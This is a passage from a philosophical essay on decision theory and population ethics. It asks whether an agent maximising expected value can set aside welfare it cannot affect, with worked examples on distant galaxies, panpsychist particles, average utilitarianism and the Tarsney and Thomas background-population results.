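where the last term is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is because the research helps only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that already thinks the act is 99 percent likely to help would perform it anyway, so research is useful only in the remaining 1 percent of cases. The last term is largest when *p* is a half. Equal credence is what lets the agent ignore the electrons when it decides about the floodgate, but it also makes research into their welfare as valuable as it can be.

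If the act would change the welfare of each of the Earth's 10⁵⁰ atoms by 10⁻⁴⁰ as much as saving a human life is worth, *S* is equivalent to 10¹⁰ lives. Suppose the research would use up money that could otherwise save a thousand people. With *p* at a half, the agent should fund the research if

$$q > \frac{2 \times 1000}{10^{10}} = 2\times10^{-7}$$

or one in five million. The weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ is invented, and *q* has to cover the chance that anyone could act on the discovery as well as the chance of making it. Even so, "vanishingly low" is too vague a description of *q* to settle the matter, since the answer depends on how *q* compares with an equally uncertain *S*.

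Gottlieb and Fischer's own argument for valence in particles also suggests where researchers might begin. Anyone who derived a person's pain from the experiences of her particles would learn something about what the particles feel. Panpsychists are nowhere near doing this, and a result about electrons in a brain might not show how to improve the life of an electron in a reservoir. Still, this possible starting point makes it hard to set *q* at zero.

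The agent could ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed, but it would then violate the independence axiom. If it prefers saving the village to saving the field, independence requires it to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the village to the same chance of saving the field. An agent that treats such chances as zero is indifferent between them.

Tomasik has a more general reason for caution. He compares the case for helping physics to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward is supposed to make it rational to believe in God. People can invent any number of such arguments, each with a different reward that seems to outweigh everything else, and he thinks nobody should take them at face value. Because these arguments compete with each other, a maximiser would need to show that research on electrons was a better choice than all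 the alternatives. But it could not reject them all merely because there were so many. It would have to estimate the probability and size of each reward, however crudely, and fund the option with the highest expected value.

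## The view that unaffected experience has value but cancels out of every choice

A maximiser has to estimate what the electrons in the reservoir might feel before it can set them aside. It does not have to do this for the creatures in the distant galaxy, because its choices do not affect their lives. It can therefore give those creatures full moral weight and still choose as if they did not exist.

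### The derivation

Suppose an agent has one boat and two groups of people are stranded by a flood. Act *A* saves ten people and act *B* saves seven. Let *F* be the value that the agent's act affects, with each life saved counting as one unit, and let *K* be all the value it does not affect, including everything in the far galaxy. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the two:

$$U = F + K$$

If the agent knows what *K* is, the comparison is simple:

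$$U(A) - U(B) = (10 + K) - (7 + K) = 3$$

If the galaxy is full of agony and *K* is −10³⁰, both outcomes are dreadful, but *A* is still better by 3.

In practice the agent won't know *K*. Suppose it thinks that −10³⁰ and 4 × 10³⁰ are equally likely. The expected value of *K* is then 1.5 × 10³⁰, and this goes into the total for both acts. In general, if *P*(*k*) is the probability that *K* has the value *k*,

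$$EU(A) = \sum_k P(k)\,(10 + k) = 10 + E[K]$$

$$EU(B) = \sum_k P(k)\,(7 + k) = 7 + E[K]$$

and the difference is 3 again. If the agent is also unsure how many people each trip would save, it can replace 10 and 7 with the expected numbers.

People reason like this about money. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings who cares only about her total wealth at 65. That total is the value of her shares plus a "background payoff", the value of everything else she owns. She can compare the funds even if she has little idea what everything else will be worth by then.

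In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argues that as long as the total is finite, the absolute difference an act makes is what matters. On this view, a gain of 3 matters even beside a total of 10³⁰. He imagines that a hundred thousand other planets have each had their own holocaust. The one on Earth would then be a tiny fraction of all the suffering there has ever been, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives.

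A machine that calculated both totals before comparing them could make a rounding error. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so 10³⁰ + 10 and 10³⁰ + 7 come out as the same number, and the machine would be indifferent between saving ten people and saving seven. To avoid this, it should leave *K* out of both totals.

### What has to be true for *K* to cancel

The derivation depends on four conditions, and philosophers have challenged all of them:

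- *Values add.* Utility has to be *F* plus *K*. Average utilitarians reject this, and it also fails for a risk-averse agent whose utility rises more and more slowly as the total value grows.
- *K is the same under every act.* Some decision theorists think an agent's choice settles what similar reasoners elsewhere choose.
- *The act gives no evidence about K.* Others think the choice is only evidence of what those reasoners do, but that the agent should take this evidence into account.
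- *Expected values are finite.* If the world contains infinitely much value, the difference between two acts may be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

*F* and *K* can be correlated without breaking any of these. For example, the agent may be unsure how bad pain is for any creature. If pain is worse than the agent thinks, the rescue matters more and the galaxy is in a worse state. But the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts are correlated, so *K* still cancels.

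This is no longer true when expected values are infinite. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* presents a case built on the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every payoff is finite, but each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

Suppose act *H* yields the result of such a game if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Act *T* yields the result of the game on tails and nothing on heads. The two acts are equally good, because they give the same chances of the same amounts. Now suppose the galaxy contains exactly as much value as *H* would yield, whichever act the agent chooses. These are the chances of each total:

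| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* plus the galaxy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| *T* plus the galaxy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The rows continue in the same way, and the only difference is that *T* gives a half chance of 2 where *H* gives a half chance of 0. So *T* is now better, even though the two acts were equally good before the agent added the same unaffected value to both.

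Wilkinson responds that the agent may ignore unaffected value only when it is statistically independent of what the acts yield. He defends this with what he calls the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. Whatever value *K* turns out to have, the agent with the boat faces the same pair of acts, with both totals shifted by the same amount. It may be comparing 10 with 7, or 1,000,010 with 1,000,007. If *A* is better in every such comparison, *A* is better overall.

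The more familiar sure-thing principle would also support this. Under that principle, one option is better than another if it would be better given every possible answer to some question. But Wilkinson thinks the principle is too strong for anyone who values a St Petersburg game above every finite amount. Two such games, played separately, offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so they are equally good. Yet whatever finite amount the first game pays, the second is worth more while its result is unknown. The sure-thing principle therefore implies that the second game is better, which contradicts their being equally good. The shifted version avoids the contradiction because these comparisons are not the same pair of options moved up or down.

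### Separability and the argument that values add

Some philosophers derive the assumption that values add from separability, the principle that parts of the world common to two outcomes make no difference to which outcome is better. Tarsney and Thomas define it for populations. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are any three populations, *X* + *Z* is the population made up of *X* and *Z* together, and ≻ means "is better than", an axiology is separable when

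$$X + Z \succ Y + Z \iff X \succ Y$$

*X* might be everyone the agent's act could affect, as they would fare if it opened the gate, and *Y* might be the same group, as they would fare if it kept the gate shut. *Z* would be the creatures in the galaxy.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, support this principle, which they call existence independence, with an example. A small group leaves Earth on a spaceship, drifts for several generations and settles on a planet of a distant star. The settlers lose contact with Earth, and from then on neither group can affect the other. When the settlers face an important decision, it seems that they should be able to work out what is best without considering how many people live on Earth or how well they live. The principle also has a practical advantage, since the settlers have no way of finding out.

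An additive axiology gives a population the value

$$V(X) = \sum_w X(w)\,f(w)$$

where *X*(*w*) is the number of welfare subjects at welfare level *w*, and *f*(*w*) is what each of them contributes. For total utilitarians, *f*(*w*) is simply *w*. Any additive axiology is separable, because *Z* adds *V*(*Z*) to both sides of the comparison. Getting from separability to additivity takes more assumptions. Blackorby and colleagues use these:

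- The axiology ranks every pair of populations, and the ranking is transitive.
- If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall.
- It makes no difference which individuals have which levels of welfare.
- When the population is fixed, small changes in welfare never produce sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Every population has a critical level, a level of welfare at which one extra person would make the world neither better nor worse.

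They report that only one family of theories satisfies separability and all these assumptions. In that family, each person contributes *g*(*w*) − *g*(*c*), where *g* is a continuous increasing function and *c* is a critical level that is the same for every population.

The assumptions imply that, of two populations of equal size, the one with the larger sum of *g*(*w*) is better. A theory might use a curved *g* to give extra weight to the badly off.

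*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that the critical level must be the same for populations of every size. Suppose that adding one person at level *c* to population *N* makes no difference to how good the world is. By separability, it still makes no difference if another population *M* also exists. *N* is now common to both sides of the comparison, so it can be removed, and adding the person to *M* alone makes no difference either. Since *M* could be any population, *c* is the critical level for all of them. A small population can therefore be compared with a large one by adding people at level *c* to the small one until the numbers match, and then comparing the sums.

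In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, a parent can either spend some money on a disabled child or have a second child and spend it on that one. In the first case the parent has a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child has 5. In the second, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Suppose the critical level is 2 and *g* leaves welfare unchanged. Adding an imaginary person at level 2 to the smaller family gives 6 + 5 + 2 = 13, against 6 + 0 + 6 = 12, so helping the first child is better by 1. Euclid, who is long dead, had the same welfare in both cases, so including him adds the same number to each total, and the parent need not know anything about him. The parent does have to decide on a critical level, because if it were 0, the totals would be 11 and 12, and having the second child would be better.

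Other sets of assumptions lead to similar results. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) derived the same family of theories from an axiom about ignoring the welfare of the dead. Wilkinson cites a theorem by Teruji Thomas (2022) with a much weaker assumption about welfare, which concerns only worlds with one person in them. Under this assumption, one such world is at least as good as another exactly when that person is at least as well off. Thomas also assumes that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, and that the range of possible worlds is wide enough.

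An axiology can be separable without being additive. Tarsney and Thomas point out that additivity also requires an Archimedean condition, roughly that enough copies of a small improvement outweigh any large one. The lexical view that Vinding mentions, on which no amount of micro-discomfort is as bad as one case of extreme suffering, violates this condition. But someone who ranks worlds by extreme suffering, and uses micro-discomfort only to break ties, can still ignore the far galaxy, because it contains the same amount of each whatever anyone does.

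Separability is also stronger than the agent at the dam needs. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) describes an egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. This egalitarian might think it wrong to create a person whose life would be slightly good but much worse than the neighbours' lives. That violates separability, since the neighbours' welfare matters even if the new person's arrival doesn't affect it. Yet the egalitarian has no reason to consider the welfare of ancient Egyptians, or of aliens too far away to communicate with. To ignore the galaxy, the agent needs separability only for beings who neither trade nor share a political community with anyone its act affects.

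### What it means to count without changing a choice

It may seem empty to say that the galaxy's pain counts if it never affects what anyone should do. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, quoted by Blackorby and colleagues, thought concern should extend to every being that can feel pleasure and pain and whose feelings are "affected by our conduct". The creatures in the galaxy do not meet the last condition. Wilkinson separates value from choice more clearly. He holds that it matters morally whether the ancient Egyptians were happy or suffered, although decisions today should not depend on it.

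Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to. Nobody can relieve the pain in the galaxy, so nobody has a duty to. The pain may still be bad, and the creatures may still have moral standing. A doctor has no duty to cure a patient whose disease is untreatable, but that patient matters as much as any other. If a cure became available, the doctor would have a duty to use it, though the patient's moral standing would be the same as before. At least part of having moral standing is being someone others would have reason to help if they could.

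Value that cancels out of every choice can also make certain feelings appropriate. Suppose a man learns that his brother drowned years ago on the other side of the world, in an accident he could not have prevented. It makes sense for him to grieve but not to feel guilty. If he only shrugs and says there was nothing he could do, he is right about that, but he seems not to have cared much about his brother. Someone who learned that a distant galaxy was full of agony could likewise feel sorrow without remorse.

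In decision theory, an agent's regret is how far its choice falls short of the best one available, which is different from sorrow. If the agent with the boat saves seven people when it could have saved ten, its regret is (10 + *K*) − (7 + *K*), or 3. The state of the galaxy cancels out of regret just as it cancels out of the choice.

Requiring sorrow in proportion to the suffering would be too demanding. Nobody could feel enough for one city, let alone a galaxy, and if other galaxies are full of contentment, there is as much reason to be glad. More plausibly, these feelings are fitting but not obligatory.

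An artificial agent with no feelings can still count experiences in a galaxy it cannot influence. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach, an agent's utilities describe which gambles it would accept, including gambles that nobody could offer. Two agents can therefore make all the same choices for as long as they exist and still have different utilities, if only one of them would give up a life on Earth to spare a million distant creatures from agony. David Pearce's ideally rational agent counts suffering beyond her cosmological horizon in this sense if she would prefer that it not exist.

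### Ignoring *K* and deleting it

An agent could leave *K* out of its calculations, or its designers could remove *K* from its utility function. The two kinds of agent would make the same choices at first, but their choices could differ if either found that it could affect more than it had thought.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky considers a photon that someone sends into empty space and that eventually passes permanently out of the sender's reach. To believe that it vanishes at that moment, the sender would have to add a law to physics for which there is no evidence. It is simpler to suppose that the photon continues to exist.

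He then replaces the photon with a spaceship on its way to found a colony in a distant supercluster. By the time the colonists arrive, they will never be able to send a message back. Suppose the launch lowers welfare on Earth by 100 units and the colonists' lives will be worth 500. An agent that values only what it will stay in contact with counts a loss of 100 and no gain, so it cancels the launch. An agent that values the colonists wherever they are expects a net gain of 400 and goes ahead. As one reader of the post noted, the colony is inside the future light cone of the person who launches the ship, but that person will never be inside the colony's future light cone. The colonists' welfare therefore belongs in *F* at launch and in *K* once the ship is out of reach, when the agent can stop thinking about it while still valuing it.

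Yudkowsky does not distinguish ignoring from deleting, but the distinction follows from the arithmetic. Suppose physicists are wrong about dark energy, and the far galaxy becomes reachable. The agent can now do either 5 units of good on Earth, or 2 on Earth and 1,000 in the galaxy.

| Act | Good done on Earth | Good done in the galaxy | Utility if the agent kept *K* | Utility if its designers deleted *K* |
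|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Earth only | 5 | 0 | *K* + 5 | 5 |
| Help both | 2 | 1,000 | *K* + 1,002 | 2 |

The agent that kept *K* helps both and does 997 units more good. The other agent helps only Earth. It has made no mistake by its own utility function, but it has chosen wrongly according to anyone who thinks the galaxy's pain is bad. The same could happen with the electrons in the reservoir if designers had deleted them from the utility function because nobody knew how to help them, and someone then found out how.

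The agent that kept *K* also has a reason to expand what it can influence. Suppose a research project would reduce welfare on Earth by 4 units and have a 1 percent chance of making it possible to help the galaxy. The project's expected value is 0.01 × 997 − 4, or about 6, so the agent should fund it. The agent without *K* would never use the discovery, so it would count only the loss of 4 units. Strictly speaking, part of the galaxy's value moves from *K* to *F* as soon as the project becomes an option, since the agent's choice now has some chance of affecting it. The agent can account for this only if the galaxy is still in its utility function.

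Wei Dai takes a similar thought further in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, suggesting that a total utilitarian might think it should have been willing to trade influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources.

This incentive could become excessive. If seemingly unreachable galaxies have 10²⁰ units of welfare at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching them has an expected value of 10⁸ units, compared with the 300 at stake in the village. Designers might delete *K* to keep the agent focused on the village, but the agent would then do nothing for the galaxies even if helping them turned out to be possible and took almost no effort.

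## Theories on which the welfare of unaffected beings changes what is best

The agent with the boat could leave the distant galaxy out of its calculation because it was adding values up, and the galaxy added the same amount to both totals. Average utilitarians instead judge a world by its average welfare, the total welfare of everyone who ever lives divided by the number of them. The creatures in the galaxy contribute to both the total and the number, so they do not simply cancel out.

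Suppose an agent can settle an empty valley with either a small village of 10 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 6, or a large village of 20 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 4. If nobody else ever exists, the small village is better. Now add a million creatures elsewhere in the galaxy, whose lives are the same whichever village the agent founds.

| Unaffected beings | Average with the small village | Average with the large village |
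|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| A million at welfare 0 | 0.0000600 | 0.0000800 |
| A million at welfare 3 | 3.0000300 | 3.0000200 |

When the million are at 0, the large village gives the higher average, because 20 people at 4 add 80 units of welfare and 10 people at 6 add only 60. When the million are at 3, villagers raise the average only to the extent that their welfare exceeds 3. That excess totals 30 in the small village (10 people at 3 above) and 20 in the large one (20 people at 1 above), so the small village again gives the higher average. The agent therefore has to know how well off creatures in another galaxy are before it can decide how many people should live in the valley.

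This happens only when the options contain different numbers of beings. If the same beings exist whether the floodgate is open or shut, the option with the higher total also has the higher average, whatever the galaxy is like. Drowning doesn't change the number of beings, because a villager who drowns still counts as someone who lived. But a flood that kills people also prevents some births, and few large decisions leave the number of future people unchanged.

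### The ancient Egypt objection

On average utilitarianism, what is best can depend on the welfare of the dead, whom no agent can influence. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, who would have a good life, and nobody else would be affected. On this theory, having the child makes the world better only if the child's life will be better than the average life, and that average includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians. If archaeologists found that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than anyone had supposed, the couple might have to conclude that having the child would make the world worse.

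Tarsney and colleagues trace this objection to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981, and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most philosophers who discuss it find the implication absurd. The Egyptians' happiness mattered to them, but it seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have a baby now.

Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, imagines that human lives have so far contained an average of 100,000 units of happiness. The climate then changes, and people have to live without winter's ice and snow. Future lives will contain only 90,000 units, which is still 90 times as many as the best lives today. An average utilitarian would have to recommend that everyone stop having children and let humanity die out.

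Hurka points out that this depends on the order of the calculation. Someone could instead average the happiness of everyone alive at each moment, and then add up the averages. The happiness of past people would then be irrelevant, and extinction would be a great loss because every later moment would contribute nothing. But on this version, killing a very happy person who was slightly less happy than everyone else would be an improvement.

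Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to prevent the Egyptians' welfare from affecting the value of a new life, without recommending murder. He assigns each life to the period in which it begins, such as a particular year, averages the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, and adds up the averages. Killing a happy person shortens a good life, which lowers the average for the year of their birth. The Egyptians were born in other years, so they have no effect on whether a new child raises or lowers the average for its own year.

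Tarsney and colleagues reply that Grill's view avoids only the most literal form of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would still need to consider the Egyptians living at the same time, across an ocean that nobody could cross. Creatures in distant galaxies are contemporaries of people on Earth too, which raises a further problem. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there may be no fact about which alien births fall in the same year as a birth on Earth.

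Their most damaging example has three people, with lifetime welfare of 11, 21 and 31. The two better-off people are born in one period, which has an average of 26, and the third is born in the next, which has an average of 11. The averages sum to 37. Now suppose the middle person is born in the later period instead, and everyone loses one unit. The averages become 30 and 15, and their sum rises to 45, although all three are worse off.

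### Accepting the dependence

Some philosophers think that the value of a life can depend on how others fare. Grill agrees with the critics that it would be strange if helping someone who already exists became half as valuable because the population turned out to be twice as large as expected. He feels differently about future people. Suppose someone sets up a trust fund for a person born in 2207, then learns that twice as many people will be alive that year as expected. Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is worth only half as much as it seemed. He thinks that how well future generations do collectively may be what matters about them.

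That may be a reasonable way to think about a generation of people who share a planet, but it is much less persuasive when the generation includes creatures in an unreachable galaxy, who have at most a date in common with the people of 2207.

An averagist could also admit that the Egyptian result is unwelcome but keep the theory anyway. Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) starts from the observation that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. Total utilitarians, for example, have to accept what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. People who want to avoid this conclusion have a reason to prefer averages, and they might think that avoiding it justifies accepting an odd dependence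 on ancient history.

The past is also less clearly irrelevant on some theories of welfare. Wilkinson mentions the view that satisfying a person's desires makes their life go better, even after they die. If an ancient Roman general wanted candles in his tomb, lighting one today may do him some good, and a historian's discovery about his wishes would be relevant to whether to light it. But the general would then be affected by the act, so the example gives little support to the claim that unaffected Egyptians matter.

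### Averages with a very large background

Tarsney and Thomas prove that an averagist's dependence on unaffected beings takes a simple form when there are enough of them. Suppose an option contains *n* people with a total welfare of *T*, and there are also *N* unaffected beings with an average welfare of *c*. The average for the whole world is

$$\frac{Nc+T}{N+n}=c+\frac{T-cn}{N+n}$$

The *c* on its own is the same for every option. If *N* is far larger than *n*, the denominator is also nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on

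$$T-cn$$

When the unaffected population is very large, an average utilitarian ranks options by the total welfare of the people in each option, minus *c* for each of those people, where *c* is the average welfare of the unaffected population. The average utilitarian therefore makes the same choices as someone who adds up welfare and uses a critical level of *c*, above which an extra person improves the world. The agent doesn't need to know anything else about the unaffected population.

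For the villages, the comparison is between 60 − 10*c* and 80 − 20*c*. These are equal when *c* is 2, so the large village is better if the galaxy's average is below 2, and the small village is better if it is above 2. The number of creatures needed to make the large village better depends on how far their average is below 2. If the average is 0, it takes more than 20 creatures. If it is 1.99, it takes more than 4,000.

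The same result holds for "variable value" views, a compromise on which extra people add a lot of value to a small population but less and less as it grows. In a large enough population, the number of people hardly matters, so these views behave like averagism.

This removes one of the main attractions of averages, that they seem to keep sheer numbers from dominating. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. An agent can raise them all to 2, or create any number of new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, an averagist prefers to help the existing people, however many new people could be created. But if there is also a vast background population with a welfare of 0, creating seven billion new people is slightly better, because it adds 10.5 billion units of welfare, while helping the existing people adds 10 billion.

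It also leads averagists to conclusions they hoped to avoid. If the background is at 0, they should prefer adding an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives to adding a smaller one of wonderful lives. If the background is very happy, they should sometimes prefer adding a few miserable lives to adding many good ones. Tarsney and colleagues give a small example with ten people at 10. Adding one person with a miserable life at −1 lowers the average to 9, but adding two people at 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 8.5. With a large background at 1,000, averagists should prefer adding one person at −100 to adding a hundred people at 900.

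Anyone who rejects separability faces results of this kind. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* reports that separability is equivalent to the rule that if one group is at least as good as another on its own, then adding it to a population is at least as good as adding the other. The two villages break this rule, because the small one is better than the large one on its own but worse when added to a million creatures at welfare level 0.

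Other agents could take advantage of this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans can influence the Milky Way only by sending messages. They create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with bland experiences and send proof. Average welfare is now close to 0, so the average utilitarians find that they should act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent is open to some kind of exploitation.

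### Theories that care about inequality

Averagists can ignore the galaxy when the number of beings is fixed, but many egalitarians cannot. Suppose an agent ranks worlds by total welfare minus a penalty for inequality, which grows with the average welfare gap between pairs of beings. The agent can raise a farmer's welfare from 8 to 10 or a villager's from 5 to 6. Helping the farmer adds more welfare, but if a great many creatures in the galaxy are at 6.5, it also widens the gap between the farmer and nearly everyone else, while helping the villager brings the villager closer to them.

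In this example, the inequality penalty is a quarter of the population multiplied by the average gap. An extra unit for someone below the whole background is then worth about 1.5 units, because it also reduces inequality, and an extra unit for someone above it is worth about 0.5. If the creatures are at 6.5, helping the farmer is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 and helping the villager is worth 1.5, so the agent should help the villager. If the creatures are at 0, both people are above the background. Helping the farmer is still worth 1 but helping the villager is worth only 0.5, so the agent should help the farmer.

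Tarsney and Thomas prove that a wide range of egalitarian theories behave like prioritarianism when the background population is large. Prioritarians add up everyone's welfare after giving extra weight to the badly off. Under the egalitarian theories, the background determines how much extra weight people at each welfare level get. To work out these weights, the agent usually needs to know how welfare is distributed in the background as well as the average, because a galaxy where everyone is at 5 and a galaxy split evenly between 0 and 10 can imply different weights.

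Other egalitarians rank all beings from worst off to best off and give less weight to each one further up. On a version called geometric rank-discounting, the weight falls by a constant proportion at every step. Suppose that the background contains very many creatures at welfare level 100, and the agent can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. The person at 1,000 ranks above all the creatures, so that person's welfare has almost no weight, and the agent should add the two people at 99. In some cases, the view also implies that adding one excellent life just below the background's best is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy".

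### How many unaffected beings there are

These results would be mathematical curiosities if the background were small. Tarsney and Thomas estimate its size from Earth's past, using deliberately low figures. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year:

$$10^{11}\times0.1\times6.6\times10^{7}=6.6\times10^{17}$$

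The same method gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years, most of them fish. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived.

There may be far more beings elsewhere. Only about one in twenty observable galaxies is within reach, and space appears so nearly flat that the whole universe must be at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and so at least 154 times the size of the reachable part. If life arises independently in many places, more than 99 percent of it is out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about the animals, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. The universe may also be infinite. The background population might then be infinite too, but it is unclear how to define its average welfare in that case.

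On a hierarchical view of moral status, a mouse might count as a fraction of a welfare subject, and Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth. If that weight is typical of mammals, it reduces the background population from 6.6 × 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁶, still a million times the number of humans alive. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³.

To see what difference the background makes, Tarsney and Thomas consider a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from existing. They suppose that the ten billion people alive now have an average welfare of 1, that the future people would have 2, that the background is at 0, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Their figures imply how small a reduction in that chance would justify giving up 1 percent of present welfare:

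| Size of the background | Smallest reduction worth the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 |
| 10¹³ | About 1 in 400,000 |
| 10²⁰ | About 1 in 2 billion |

The last figure is practically the same as a total utilitarian's. An averagist who ignored animals and aliens would think the catastrophe was bad but not overwhelmingly so, whereas one who counted fish that have already died would make preventing it an overwhelming priority.

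These numbers also change the Egypt objection. If every human who has ever lived had been 10 units happier than anyone thought, the average over 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals would rise by less than two millionths of a unit, so almost nothing Egyptologists could discover would affect the couple's decision. But the couple would have to consider the welfare of prehistoric mammals such as shrews, which hardly seems more relevant than that of ancient Egyptians.

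We can only guess at the background's average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background consists mostly of small animals that die young. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything.

### Particles as a background population

Tarsney and Thomas count animals and aliens rather than particles, but their arithmetic applies to any welfare subject. If the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe are welfare subjects, they outnumber all the vertebrates in Earth's past by about 10⁵⁹ to one, so the average welfare of the background population is practically the average welfare of an atom.

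Even nearby atoms can belong to this background. Tarsney and Thomas define it by how many beings are certain to exist at each welfare level, regardless of which beings they are. If opening the floodgate moves the reservoir's particles without changing their welfare, they all belong to the background. They would also all belong to it if some rose from one welfare level to another while an equal number fell from the higher level to the lower.

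Suppose first that the particles' experiences are neutral on balance, so that *c* is 0. An average utilitarian should then act like a total utilitarian. Any new person whose life is worth living improves the world.

The result is stranger if *c* is not 0, because the average is taken over lifetime welfare, and an electron's great age could make up for its tiny welfare range. An electron that had always been at the top of its range could have as much lifetime welfare as the best possible human life. If most particles were like this, nearly every new child would lower the average, and it would be best for humanity to die out, as in Hurka's world without winter. If most particles had always been at the bottom of their range, creating a person who would be tortured for decades could improve the world.

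Nobody can tell which it is, but this ignorance does less damage here than it did at the floodgate, where the agent had to multiply any slight imbalance in its probabilities by the number of particles. Here it only has to average over the possible critical levels. Suppose that *c* is either 100 or −100, with odds of 50.1 to 49.9 in favour of 100. The expected value of *c* is

$$0.501\times100-0.499\times100=0.2$$

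and it would be the same if there were a trillion times as many particles. An agent that maximises expected average welfare would use a critical level of 0.2, so it would treat almost every life worth living as an improvement.

### Giving particles almost no weight

Even if each particle has very little welfare, particles set the averagist's critical level just as firmly as before, provided that each still counts as one being. They bring the average close to 0, so the averagist becomes a total utilitarian in practice.

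The alternative is to count each particle as a tiny fraction of a being, as Kagan does with mice. With a weight of one fiftieth, the particles would still count as 2 × 10⁷⁸ beings. For them to count for less than the past mammals at full weight, each particle's weight would have to be below

$$\frac{6.6\times10^{17}}{10^{80}}=6.6\times10^{-63}$$

If the mammals are also worth only a fiftieth each, the limit is fifty times lower. Nobody has a theory of moral weight precise enough to show that a particle falls below that limit. Weighting beings by lifespan would make the problem worse, since electrons last far longer than people.

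Weighting by cortical neurons does work, because a particle has none and would get a weight of exactly zero. But a panpsychist needs a reason to think that neurons are what matters. Someone who believes that pleasure and pain require a nervous system has such a reason, but probably wouldn't have regarded particles as welfare subjects anyway. Tarsney and Thomas also worry, more generally, that counting some beings as less than one conflicts with the ideal of equal consideration.

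### Uncertainty about whether particles count

Most people who take panpsychism seriously are unsure whether it is true, and this turns out to help the averagist much more than small weights do. Let *p* be the probability that particles are welfare subjects. If they are, the background has *N₁* members, about 10⁸⁰, with an average of *c₁*. If they are not, it has *N₀* members, perhaps 5 × 10²⁰, with an average of *c₀*. Adding a child with a lifetime welfare of *b* changes the expected average by about

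$$(1-p)\,\frac{b-c_0}{N_0}+p\,\frac{b-c_1}{N_1}$$

Because *N₁* is so much larger than *N₀*, the child makes far less difference to the average if particles count. Even if the agent is 99.9999 percent sure that they do, the one-in-a-million chance that they don't matters far more to its decision, unless the gap between *b* and *c₁* is vastly larger than the gap between *b* and *c₀*. If the gaps are similar in size, the agent should choose as if particles did not count unless its doubt that they count is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

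This is the reverse of what happens to a total utilitarian, for whom even a tiny probability that atoms matter can outweigh everything else. It also weakens the case for letting possible alien civilisations set the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas's result for risky choices assumes that a large background is certain to exist. When its size is uncertain, the possibilities with fewer beings have the most influence on an agent that maximises expected average welfare.

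Another way to extend averagism to uncertain cases, which Tarsney and Thomas attribute to McCarthy and colleagues (2020), is to divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of beings. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that 10⁸⁰ atoms are welfare subjects, the expected number of beings is at least 10⁷⁴, nearly all of them atoms. The atoms then determine the critical level unless *p* is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰, so an agent who is almost certain that panpsychism is false would still have to act as if it were true.

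An agent that maximises a utility function cannot rank options by dividing expected total welfare by the expected number of beings, because that rule violates the independence axiom. The small village, with an average of 6, is better than the large one, with an average of 4. Now suppose a coin toss will produce either the village the agent chooses or a world with only a million creatures at 0. For the small village, the expected total is 30 and the expected number of beings is 500,005, which gives 0.00006. For the large village, the figures are 40 and 500,010, which gives 0.00008. The large village now ranks higher, but independence requires that mixing both options with the same chance of the same outcome leave their ranking unchanged. A maximiser that cares about averages therefore has to use the expected average, and particles will hardly ever change what it does unless the agent is almost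 certain that they are welfare subjects.

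## How attitudes to risk make unaffected experience matter

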